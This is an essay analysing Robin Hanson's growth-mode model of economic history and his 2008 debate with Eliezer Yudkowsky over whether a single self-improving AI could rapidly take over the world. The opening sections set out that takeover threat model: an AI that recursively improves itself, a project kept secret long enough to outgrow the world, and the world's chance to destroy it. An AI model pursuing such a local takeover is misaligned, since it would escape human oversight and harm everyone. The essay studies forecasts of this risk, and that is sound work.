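# Robin Hanson's growth-mode argument against a local AI takeover

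## The question in 2008: would one AI take over, or would the whole economy speed up?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used the history of economic growth to forecast how machine intelligence would change the world. He divided the past into foraging, then farming, then industry. He called these growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. The economy grew much faster in each mode than in the one before. Hanson expected machine intelligence to bring another such jump across the whole economy, with no single AI project getting far enough ahead to take control.

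Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, feared a local takeover, in which one AI or one small project quickly outgrows the rest of the world and gains control of it. He thought this was a serious possibility because an AI that can redesign itself gets better at redesigning itself, and he argued that this loop could lead to such a takeover. The debaters called this rapid self-improvement "foom".

### The debaters and the blog

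Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's author page *Robin Hanson*. Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that was called the Singularity Institute in 2008. He told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he introduces himself as a decision theorist at some parties.

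Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgment, and argued there in two rounds. Hanson posted his growth forecast on 20 June 2008, Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with what he called a "down payment" on his own view, and Hanson replied the same day. Then both went travelling. The second, longer round ran from 12 November to mid-December and included guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman.

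Most of what people now read of this exchange comes from Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of more than 700 pages published by MIRI. MIRI's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook!* (2013) explains that the book contains the posts, a summary by Kaj Sotala, a technical report and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) records the motion for that debate, which was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. This is probably the most concise statement of the dispute. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

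### One project, or everyone at once

Hanson opened the November round with a story about an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself and uses the better tools to make still better ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He thought a self-improving AI project was the same plan with a different tool, and he asked why anyone who would dismiss UberTool should believe in the AI project.

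A few days later he wrote out Yudkowsky's case as he understood it. A machine can rewrite its source code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. So a machine has an advantage at improving itself, and the smarter it gets, the faster it improves. A system with a faster growth rate wins in the end, however far behind it starts. If the difference in rates is large enough, a single computer could go "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to taking over the world. A commenter under *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a discussion thread about the live debate, described this scenario as an "AI in a basement" that goes foom.

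Yudkowsky accepted this only in part. He called a primitive AI that fooms into a sophisticated one just one major entry in his "bestiary" of possible paths. In a list of his positions from December 2008, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he wrote that a foom lasting two years would still be enough for his argument. Hanson pointed out that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of". I think this exchange in the comments matters for anyone who remembers the debate as one about days against decades, because it shows that the two would still have disagreed about a much slower foom.

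In Hanson's picture, no single project takes over. Yudkowsky tried to describe this view, warning that he might be attacking a straw man. In his version, many different AIs exist side by side, each at or above human level in its own specialty, and none does everything. They trade knowledge and skills. Together with their owners and the firms around them, they go through a collective foom that none could manage alone, and the gains reach trading partners and suppliers throughout the world economy. Growth still compounds, as it does now, but with a much shorter doubling time.

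Hanson expected fast change, though people often remember him as expecting slow change. In June 2008 he forecast that the next transition, the change from one growth mode to a faster one, would take a few years at most, and that the economy would afterwards double every week to every month. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has him expecting "a gradual affair" in which people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries. The essay is right about the many inventors but wrong about the pace. Hanson and Yudkowsky were both predicting an upheaval by any ordinary standard, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky later called his own forecast a "local hard takeoff" and Hanson's a "nonlocal economic acceleration."

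If one project ends up with overwhelming power, the goals of its AI determine the future, and Yudkowsky's main concern was how to build an AI with good goals (a "Friendly" AI, in his term). If thousands of firms and machines speed up together, no single set of goals matters that much, and the familiar problems of competition, trade and law become more important. Hanson approved of somebody working on the takeover scenario even if its odds were small, but he complained that if enough people overestimated those odds, it would draw attention away from other important scenarios.

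### Points of agreement, and the odds

On 18 November 2008, in a post titled "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he took to be common ground. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and was already worth thinking about. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would arrive in the next few decades. There were two feasible ways to build it. Programmers could write a mind directly, using a few big insights and many little ones, or they could copy a real human brain into software (brain emulation). Hanson also wrote that some people should be working on friendly machine intelligence, and that many people said silly things on the subject, but it was better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.

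The two remaining points are about method, and they slightly weaken Hanson's own argument. He granted that mathematics and deep insights can be powerful relative to "trend fitting and crude analogies". He also granted that long-term historical trends suggest future events, "but not strongly so", which means he never offered the growth record as proof.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's smaller disagreement was about the route to machine intelligence. Hanson thought brain emulation would probably come first, since trend projections put it two to six decades away and most older AI researchers thought success by direct programming was many decades off. Yudkowsky favoured direct programming. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Hanson's position has aged badly because machine learning has moved much faster than brain emulation. His growth forecast doesn't depend on emulation coming first, however. In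 his June reply to Yudkowsky, he described his history as one of population and resource use, "largely agnostic" about which innovations caused the jumps.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". These estimates exclude a takeover by an emulated mind or by a project that the world had watched grow for years, so Hanson's low figure is weak evidence of his view of the danger in general.

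Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Hanson used concepts from the study of economic growth, which many researchers had tried out on many cases, and he thought Yudkowsky was relying on concepts of his own. He wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky to show how these led to a single, suddenly superpowerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the idea well before him, as an "intelligence explosion" driven by the feedback of a smart mind making itself smarter. Hanson knew that, but he found the earlier descriptions "pretty hand-wavy" compared with what economists usually work out when they argue about growth.

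### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Economists' arguments about growth start from the exponential curve. A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its size, as CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, defines it. If *x* is the size and *r* the growth rate, then d*x*/d*t* = *rx*. The rate stays the same however large *x* becomes, so every doubling takes equally long. That length is the doubling time:

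*T* = ln 2 / *r* ≈ 0.69 / *r*

An economy growing at 4.6% a year doubles in 0.69 / 0.046 = 15 years, which is about the doubling time Hanson used for the present world economy. At the slow end of his forecast range, the economy would double every month, so after twelve doublings in a year it would be about 4,000 times larger.

In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the growth rate itself rises with size. In the simplest case, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², so something twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the one after that 25, and so on. The infinite series of doublings adds up to only 200 years, at which point the curve reaches infinity. No real economy can do this, so a hyperbolic curve must stop describing the economy accurately before that date.

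In mathematics, a point where growth becomes infinite is called a singularity, and CITP credits the writer Vernor Vinge with first applying the word to machine intelligence. Hanson used it more loosely, for jumps from one exponential growth mode to a faster one. Growth stays finite throughout. The difference also matters for interpreting past growth. *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts Hanson's several exponential modes with the work of the economist Michael Kremer, who fitted a single accelerating curve to the long-run data.

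It also separates the two forecasts. Yudkowsky thought that once computers were doing the research on computers, the result "should not just be a faster doubling time". He expected growth faster than any exponential, though he allowed that it might look exponential over a short enough period. Hanson restated the takeover story in doublings to show how much growth it required. He guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, "or sixty doublings", to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. Sixty doublings is about eighteen orders of magnitude, so his figures are approximate. Sixty in a week means one about every three hours. Yudkowsky said that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to him either, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He imagined some years of work to bring the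 AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude between that point and nanotechnology.

### Outside view and inside view

The dispute over the numbers rested on an older one about how to forecast. Taking an outside view means forecasting a case from the statistics of similar past cases, called its reference class. If a student handed in the last three essays one day before the deadline, the outside-view forecast is that the next one will also be handed in a day before the deadline. Taking an inside view means forecasting a case by reasoning about its own causes and details. The same student, thinking through the plan for this essay, may expect to finish ten days early.

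The outside view is clearly more accurate for predicting when students will finish homework. Yudkowsky describes research in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They reported finishing their earlier essays one day before the deadline too. The standard source for the distinction between the inside and outside views is a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo on overconfident planning, cited in *Inside vs. outside view* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

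Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether any of this carries over to AI on a mailing list three years before the blog debate. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky (2005) answered in the same thread that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. He thought that the method needs cases that are almost interchangeable, and that people tend to choose their analogies after they have decided what the answer should be.

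In 2005 Hanson used the outside view as a reason to expect less change than enthusiasts did. By June 2008 he was using it to forecast an economy that doubles every few weeks. His reference class was now the few earlier jumps in the growth rate, which he had begun fitting to data in 1998.

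## 1998 to 2000: Hanson's model of history as a sequence of exponential growth modes

Hanson (1998) wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post of 5 June, that the history of the world economy looked like a sequence of exponential growth modes. The current mode had lasted about a century, with a doubling time of 15 years. If history was a guide, he wrote, the economy might move to a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

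He revised the paper behind this message several times. He announced a new version on 22 March 2000 in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) and another, with newer figures for prehistoric population, on 12 April in his follow-up, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000). The version of 3 May 2000, cited here as Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, has two different fits to the data and the forecasts he drew from each. Another version followed in December.

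Others had fitted curves to human history before Hanson. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity in the early twenty-first century, and their work became an infamous warning against taking a model too literally. Later modellers, including Kremer, corrected for the recent slowdown in population growth. Many historians had described the past as a few distinct stages without fitting curves to it. Hanson put those stages into a formal model, which as far as he knew nobody had done before.

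### Two million years in 54 points

Hanson measured the size of the economy by world product, the total value of everything produced in the world, because he needed a measure that worked for every period. Population works well for most of history, because people who learned to produce more mainly had more surviving children and stayed about as poor as before. It works badly for the last century or two, when wealth grew faster than population.

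Economic historians had estimates of world product for only the last century or two, but Brad De Long, an economist at Berkeley, had just extended them back a million years. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), he multiplied population figures from Kremer by output per person. For output per person he had Angus Maddison's estimates from 1820 onwards, and he noticed that until the Second World War population grew faster when people were richer. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more output per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that the same relation held earlier and used it to estimate income from population growth. Population grew very slowly for most of history, so this method puts income near subsistence throughout. In his preferred series, income stays between $89 and $195 a head from one million BC to 1800, and nearly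 all the growth in world product before 1800 comes from population growth.

De Long also tried to allow for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, and he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four. He also published a series without this adjustment, but Hanson used the one with it.

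For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long relied on three population estimates from 1960, which Hanson regarded as old speculation. In the May version, Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates. The first, suggested by genetic evidence, was about 10,000 people around two million BC. The second was about half a million people at some time between one million and 500,000 BC, which he entered at 750,000 BC. These are the only two of the finished series' 54 points that fall before 10,000 BC.

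Arithmetic on the endpoints nearly reproduces the growth rate Hanson found for foragers. Population rises from 10,000 to 4 million, De Long's figure for 10,000 BC. That is a factor of 400, or 8.6 doublings, in 1.99 million years, or one doubling every 230,000 years. Any formula that passes near those points will give about the same answer, so the forager doubling time is only as reliable as a few population estimates. Later researchers disagreed about how far to rely on such estimates.

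### A sum of four exponentials

Hanson's simpler model in the May version adds up four exponential curves:

*W*(*t*) = *A*₁ · 2^(*t*/*T*₁) + *A*₂ · 2^(*t*/*T*₂) + *A*₃ · 2^(*t*/*T*₃) + *A*₄ · 2^(*t*/*T*₄)

Here *W* is world product at time *t*, each *T* is a doubling time, and each *A* sets the size of its term at time zero. All four terms exist from the beginning, but the faster-growing ones are too small at first to make a visible difference. Each in turn overtakes the slower ones.

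Hanson chose the eight numbers to minimize the squared errors in the logarithm of world product. Using logarithms gives a 50% error in 5000 BC the same weight as a 50% error in 1950. Otherwise the twentieth century would dominate the fit, because world product grew more than ten-million-fold over the whole series.

The slowest term in the best fit doubles every 230,000 years and describes foraging, which Hanson called "hunting". The farming term doubles every 860 years and becomes the largest in about 4700 BC. A term that doubles every 58 years overtakes it in 1730, and the industry term, which doubles every 15 years, becomes the largest in 1903.

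Hanson had no obvious name for the 58-year term and marked it with question marks in his table. He thought it was there only because a plain sum cannot produce a slow transition. In a sum, the overall growth rate is the average of the parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares. Suppose farming, doubling every 860 years, gave way directly to industry, doubling every 15. For industry to go from a tenth of the total to nine-tenths, its ratio to farming has to grow 81-fold, which takes 6.3 doublings at about 15 years each, or just under a century.

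The real change was slower. In De Long's preferred series, the doubling time was roughly 140 years in the early eighteenth century, 48 in the early nineteenth, 26 in the early twentieth and 15 in the late twentieth. Hanson modeled the transition between farming and industry with an exponential term that doubles every 58 years. When he left it out and used three terms, the fit was visibly much worse.

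Hanson reported an average error of 1.8% for the four-term sum and 10% for his best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. Later researchers revisited this comparison. He probably measured the errors on the logarithmic scale he used for fitting, since the four-term sum must often miss world product itself by much more than 2%. De Long's series stays flat from the year 1 to 400 and falls by 19% between 1100 and 1300, while the sum keeps rising. Hanson noted that the main misses came from ups and downs lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which the model leaves out.

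### The CES combination of three modes

To get rid of the unexplained term, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that allows slow transitions. Economists use the CES combination (constant elasticity of substitution) to describe how two inputs jointly produce something. Hanson used it to join an old growth mode *x* to a new one *y*:

*C*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The power *a* sets how sharp the transition is. At *a* = 1 the formula is the plain sum again. As *a* gets larger, the total comes closer to whichever of *x* and *y* is bigger, and the economy switches more abruptly from one growth rate to the other. As *a* shrinks towards zero, the transition gets longer.

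The growth rate of the total makes this clearer. If *x* grows at the rate *g*ₓ and *y* at the rate *g*ᵧ, then the total grows at

*g* = (1 − *s*) · *g*ₓ + *s* · *g*ᵧ, where *s* = *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)

The weight *s* moves from 0 to 1 as *y* overtakes *x*, and a small *a* makes it move slowly. As *a* approaches zero, *s* stays close to one half, so the economy keeps growing at the average of the two rates. Hanson was right that the transition then takes for ever, but slightly off in writing that *a* = 0 amounts to multiplying *x* by *y*, which would make their growth rates add.

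With three modes he used the formula twice, joining foraging to farming and then joining the result to industry, with a separate power for each transition. Three sizes, three doubling times and two powers make eight adjustable numbers, as many as in the four-term sum, so the better fit cannot come from extra parameters. It was only a little better. The average error was 1.7% and the total squared error was 8.5% smaller. The May version has these results:

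| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode, in doublings | Growth it added, in doublings | Transition power *a* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

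A speed-up of 7.2 doublings means industry grows about 145 times (2^7.2) as fast as farming. The added-growth column compares world product at the end of a mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. On this measure, industry had already multiplied world product nearly 600 times (about 2^9.2) by 2000.

Hanson took the row for animal brains from fossil studies, not from the fit. In those studies, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these give a doubling time of 34 million years for the largest brain. He admitted that brain size was not directly comparable with world product, but he included it because an economy of human-like creatures could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain.

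For the weight *s* to go from 10% to 90% in the change from farming to industry, (*y*/*x*)^*a* has to grow 81-fold. With *a* = 0.094, *y*/*x* has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/0.094), which is about 67 doublings. Industry gains on farming by one doubling about every 6.3 years, so the transition takes about 430 years, from around 1806 to around 2234, with its midpoint in 2020. With a plain sum and the same doubling times, it would take 40 years.

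For the change from foraging to farming, with a power of 2.4, the same calculation gives 2.6 doublings at a little over 900 years each, or about 2,400 years. Although this is more than five times as long as the industrial transition, Hanson called the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth, because he measured each transition's length in doubling times of the new mode. The industrial transition takes 67 of them.

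Hanson thought the two powers made historical sense. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced foraging. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology often improved farming.

### Why industry "dominates" only from 2020

In the March 2000 version, industry begins to dominate in 2019. Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a reply on the mailing list, at first took the date for a typo. Farmers were a tiny part of the American population, so he asked whether farming could really still produce more than industry. He also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years, when the Dow Jones stock index had doubled only every 15 to 20 years for most of the century.

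Hanson replied the same day (2000) that the economy grows only half as fast in the middle of the transition as it will at the end, so the model implies a doubling time of 15 years over the last half century. The parameters in the table confirm this. They give a doubling time for the whole economy of about 27 years in 1900, 14 in 2000 and 12.5 in 2020. The doubling time would get close to 6.3 years only in the twenty-third century.

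He had no ready answer to the question about farming and promised to look into it. In the May version he conceded that "farming" and "industry" could not be literal names for the two modes, because much of the economy outside farming had to count as part of the old mode.

The formula makes it even harder to read *x* and *y* literally as two sectors of the economy. At the crossover, *x* equals *y*, and the total is 2^(1/*a*) times either one. In a plain sum that factor would be 2, but at *a* = 0.094 it is about 1,600. So *x* and *y* cannot be two sectors whose output adds up to world product, and real farms and factories cannot be sorted into one or the other.

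In 2004, Hanson still held to the 6-year figure, writing in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the transition to industry was not over and that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. This figure is an extrapolation, since the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years. It matters because his best-known forecast for the next growth mode starts from 6.3 years rather than 15.

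### How a faster mode gets started

Hanson accepted that a model with three modes implies that only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history were fundamental. He argued that some activities always grow much faster than the economy around them, and that nearly all of them slow down when they run into the limits of that economy. Very rarely, one changes the economy so deeply that everything else speeds up to match it. Such an activity should already exist, in small amounts, long before it affects total growth. Farming fits this well, because farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before the transition date of about 5000 BC.

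For industry, Hanson looked for something that was already growing at the new rate while the rest of the economy was still growing slowly, and he found science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, at a time when world product took around a century to double. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Hanson suggested that the new mode might be a different way of spreading knowledge. Under farming, seeds and tools had spread from place to place among people who were not very specialised, whereas under industry, knowledge passed through networks of specialists who wrote to one another about their subjects. He thought the evidence for this was weak, and it is, because it is only a rough match between a few doubling times, and his two fits give different doubling times for industry. The sum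 model's 15 years corresponds to published papers, and the CES model's 6 years to some much broader measure of scientific activity.

The simplest explanation Hanson knew of for why faster growth did not start earlier was that a new mode may be impossible in an economy below a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a bigger economy may give people more chances to stumble on a new mode. In both cases the transition comes when the economy reaches roughly a certain size, whatever the date. This gave Hanson a reason to measure the length of a mode in doublings.

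In Hanson's model, a small, fast-growing sector eventually sets the growth rate of the whole economy. This part of the model matters most for his later dispute with Yudkowsky, because an AI project that outgrows the world would also start as a small, fast-growing sector. The model accounts for the sector's size but not for how many people own it, so the curves are the same whether one firm or a million run the new mode. Hanson therefore needed a separate argument that the gains would spread.

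### The test on data up to 1900

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for 2000 with what happened. World product grew by a factor of 37 over the century. The sum of four exponentials forecast a factor of 35, while the CES combination, which he preferred, forecast only 22. The CES combination had the new doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the crossover at about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model was less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

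Even the factor of 22 is a decent forecast, since it implies an average doubling time of about 22 years over the century, and the true figure was about 19. But the test is easier than it looks, because Hanson chose the formulas after seeing the twentieth century.

The factor of 37 also depends on De Long's adjustment for new goods. In De Long's preferred series, output rises from $1.1 trillion in 1900 to $41 trillion in 2000, the 37-fold increase that Hanson used. Without the adjustment, it rises from $2.05 trillion to $38.3 trillion, or about 19-fold. The lower figure does not refute Hanson's models, because they would have given different forecasts if he had fitted them to that series. But about half of the factor of 37 comes from a correction that De Long called somewhat arbitrary. Finney was alarmed to learn of the correction from the March version, in which Hanson had compared results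 with and without it. He wondered whether estimating world product over such long periods was meaningful at all.

### From three speed-ups to a doubling time in weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the speed-up at each transition is a random draw from one distribution, which does not change over time. Past speed-ups therefore suggest how large the next one might be.

In the CES model, the past speed-ups are 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings, or factors of about 155, 245 and 145. The current mode has a final doubling time of 6.3 years (329 weeks). If the next speed-up matched one of these factors, the new doubling time would be 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, respectively. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

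The forecast's precision comes from the choice of formula. In the sum model, the 58-year term splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps, with speed-ups of about 15 and 4. Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, the four past speed-ups give a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The sum model's range is therefore about three weeks to four years, while the CES model, which fits the same data about equally well, gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson had reason to prefer the CES model because it needs no mystery term, but the difference in fit is far too small to decide between them. The sum model also did better on the test with data up to 1900.

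Three samples are also very few. If all the speed-ups come from one distribution, the next one has only an even chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the previous three, because the last of four random draws will be the largest or smallest half the time. One of Hanson's three speed-ups compares the growth of human population with the growth of animal brains. Without it, the next speed-up has a one in three chance of falling between the remaining two.

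*A note on historical economic growth*, a later Cold Takes blog post on the same data, argues that there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but that Hanson's forecast is a reasonable best guess if they do. This seems about right, though the best guess should be a much wider range than one week.

To illustrate such a transition, Hanson assumed that the new mode had a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same power as industry, 0.094, and that it first became noticeable in 2041. In that year the growth rate would be 6% higher than before, so an economy growing at 5% would grow at 5.3%. In the previous year the difference would have been less than 0.4%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the period from two million BC to 2040.

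A smooth transition in Hanson's sense can therefore be very quick. Going from 10% to 90% of the way still takes about 67 doublings, but at 2.3 weeks each, that is about three years. This is why Hanson could describe the shift to industry as a gradual change spread over centuries and still expect, in 2008, that the next transition would take a few years at most.

A doubling time of two weeks means 26 doublings in a year, which would multiply the economy by about 67 million. In the May version, Hanson granted that it was hard to see in any detail how an economy could grow that fast. As a partial precedent, he noted that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades. Several writers also expected computers to replace most human labour at some point, perhaps when a desktop machine matched the raw computing power of a brain in the mid-2020s. In a separate model of his,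 the economy might then double every year or faster. He added that forecasts of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic to the people living before them.

Even if the economy doubled only every two years in the next mode, and did so twenty times, more than in any earlier mode, that mode would be over in forty years. Hanson also thought it very likely that the economy would hit fundamental physical limits within a few decades of that.

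### When the next transition would come

The dates are much less certain than the speed, as the test on data up to 1900 had already suggested. Hanson measured the length of a mode in more than one way, and the resulting dates range from 1963 to 2162.

One way to estimate the date of the next transition is to count how many times world product doubled during each mode. In the CES model, it doubled 7.6 times during farming and 8.9 times during foraging. Industry had passed both figures by the end of the twentieth century, so the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Only the comparison with animal brains, at 16 doublings, gives a date in the future, 2072. In the sum model, the same method gives 1963, 2032 and 2066, with 2162 for the comparison with brains.

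The other way is to count how many times a mode doubles while it is dominant. Farming dominated from 4856 BC to 2020, nearly 6,900 years, which is about 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. If industry lasts for the same number of doublings, at 6.3 years each, it ends about 48 years after 2020, which gives Hanson's date of 2067. The same calculation gives 2075 with foraging and 2120 with animal brains.

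These later dates agree with his claim that the transition would probably come within a century. But they depend on counting from the crossover date of 2020, which had moved by forty years when the model was refit to data up to 1900. The failed dates of 1976 and 1996 are also a problem for him. He assumed that modes add similar amounts of growth, and by that measure the current mode had already outlasted both of its predecessors without a transition. Two samples are too few to rule out a longer third mode, but the same limitation applies to the samples that gave the dates he preferred.

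Another paper from June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), used a different method and gave a later date. Hanson modeled the supply and demand for investment. In his model, growth stays slow as long as people's impatience to consume limits the return on investment, and it can become very fast once people save and invest nearly everything they can. From the trend in saving since 1750, he estimated that the economy might reach that point in roughly a century and a half. He also argued that no single technology was likely to bring it much closer, because a technology that improves one input soon runs into shortages of the others. The growth-mode paper uses a pure outside view with no such mechanism, and it gave a transition several decades earlier and a far more definite growth rate.

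Hanson's wording became more cautious during 2000, while the growth rate he forecast stayed about the same. In the abstract of 12 April he wrote that a new mode within the next century was "likely". The May version concluded that the economy would probably change to a mode with a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks". A later version, quoted by Cold Takes, said only that the economy "could" change, to a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less. By December, his abstract for *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* said that the record "weakly" suggested a new mode with a doubling time in days. The change from weeks to days does not necessarily mean a new estimate, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is nine to sixteen days. In 2008 he gave a wider range, from a week to a month.

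## 2008: Hanson's inference that machine intelligence would spread through the world economy

In June 2008 Hanson presented his growth modes to a general audience in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In his earlier paper he had projected a faster mode from the historical record without committing to a cause. In the article he said the cause would be machines that can do most human mental work, and explained why he thought no lesser innovation would be enough to start it.

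Hanson complained on his blog that the printed opening was bolder than his last draft. In print he expected a break in history more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions, but in the draft he had written only that one as dramatic as those revolutions might come. He was also sad that the contributors to the issue rarely answered one another's arguments. He and Yudkowsky had their first exchange later that month.

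### Why small innovations average out

A tractor has thousands of parts, and each part can depend on dozens of technologies. A large improvement in one part usually makes the whole tractor only slightly better, and further improvements to that part help less and less. Hanson gave the example of personal computer buyers, who got twice as much computing power for their money every couple of years, yet whose word processors and spreadsheets seemed only a little better.

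An economy contains a huge number of such devices and organisations, so Hanson expected it to improve more smoothly than any of them. Statistics gives a reason to agree, because when a total has *n* independent parts of similar size, its relative fluctuations are proportional to 1/√*n*. A total of 10,000 parts therefore fluctuates, relative to its size, a hundredth as much as one part does. But Hanson was looking for innovations that improve nearly all the parts at once, and their effects don't average out because the parts no longer vary independently.

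Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003 fit this picture. World product grew fairly steadily even though technology changed enormously, and Hanson found no short-term acceleration attributable to a particular technology.

Hanson also held that most small improvements come from the people who build and use things, rather than from research laboratories. The more people use something, the more it tends to improve. He uses this in the article to help explain smooth growth. It also bears on the takeover question, because a secret project has few outside users to learn from.

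### Why the cause had to be a replacement for human labour

In the rich countries of 2008, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each made up only a small percentage of the economy. Hanson argued that even radical nanotechnology would only make the capital used in manufacturing much cheaper, and he put manufacturing at less than 10% of American output. A simple calculation supports him. If a sector that used 10% of the economy's resources suddenly needed none, the freed resources would raise output everywhere else by 10/90, or about 11%. This one-time gain equals a little over two years of growth at the 2008 rate.

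Almost everything requires human time and attention. About two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, and Hanson thought much of the rest paid for labour indirectly. So a cheap substitute for people would affect the whole economy.

Hanson used a landscape of tasks to explain why machines had replaced workers for centuries without causing such an explosion. The tasks that people do best, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground, and the sea covers those that machines do best. As machines get cheaper or smarter, the sea rises. Workers whose tasks are flooded lose out, but the work still done by people becomes more valuable because it complements what the machines do. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, machinists and designers earned more while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. Up to 2008, the gains to other workers had mostly been larger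 than the losses.

Hanson thought this could change if the sea reached a wide plateau, where a small rise would flood a vast number of jobs at once. He expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were brain emulations, since a copy of a human mind would be about as good as a human at most tasks. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars to build, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands.

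He gave three reasons why the economy would then grow much faster. Firms could make machine workers far more quickly than parents and schools can produce human ones, which could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. The price of computing had long been falling much faster than the economy grew, so once most workers were computers, the cost of a worker would fall at that rate too. And a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so they would improve faster.

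Hanson thought his forecast required only that machines do most important mental tasks as well as people do. They did not have to become smarter than people or redesign themselves, as in Yudkowsky's feedback loop.

The mechanism makes a large speed-up plausible, but it doesn't imply a doubling time of weeks, which Hanson got by extrapolating the earlier transitions. Quadrupling the growth rate would cut a doubling time of 15 years to just under four. If the cost of workers fell as fast as the cost of computing, the economy might double about every two years. The feedback from growth to better computers would have to speed up growth another eightfold to cut the doubling time to even three months, and Hanson didn't estimate the size of that effect.

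### A week to a month, or three weeks to three months?

Hanson wrote that farming had grown about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. If the next transition matched these, he continued, the economy's doubling time would fall from about 15 years to "somewhere from a week to a month". That range is a slip, because dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

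Fifteen years is about 780 weeks. Dividing by 250 gives 3.1 weeks, and dividing by 60 gives 13 weeks, so the range should be about three weeks to three months. The economy would have to speed up about 780-fold to go from 15 years to one week.

The printed range fits much better with the final doubling time of 6.3 years that Hanson had estimated for industry in the CES model. That is 329 weeks, and the same two divisions give 1.3 and 5.5 weeks. He probably carried the old forecast over into an article that used the simpler 15-year figure. But the factor of 60 is 900 years divided by 15, so it is inconsistent with an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which makes the speed-up from farming to industry about 145.

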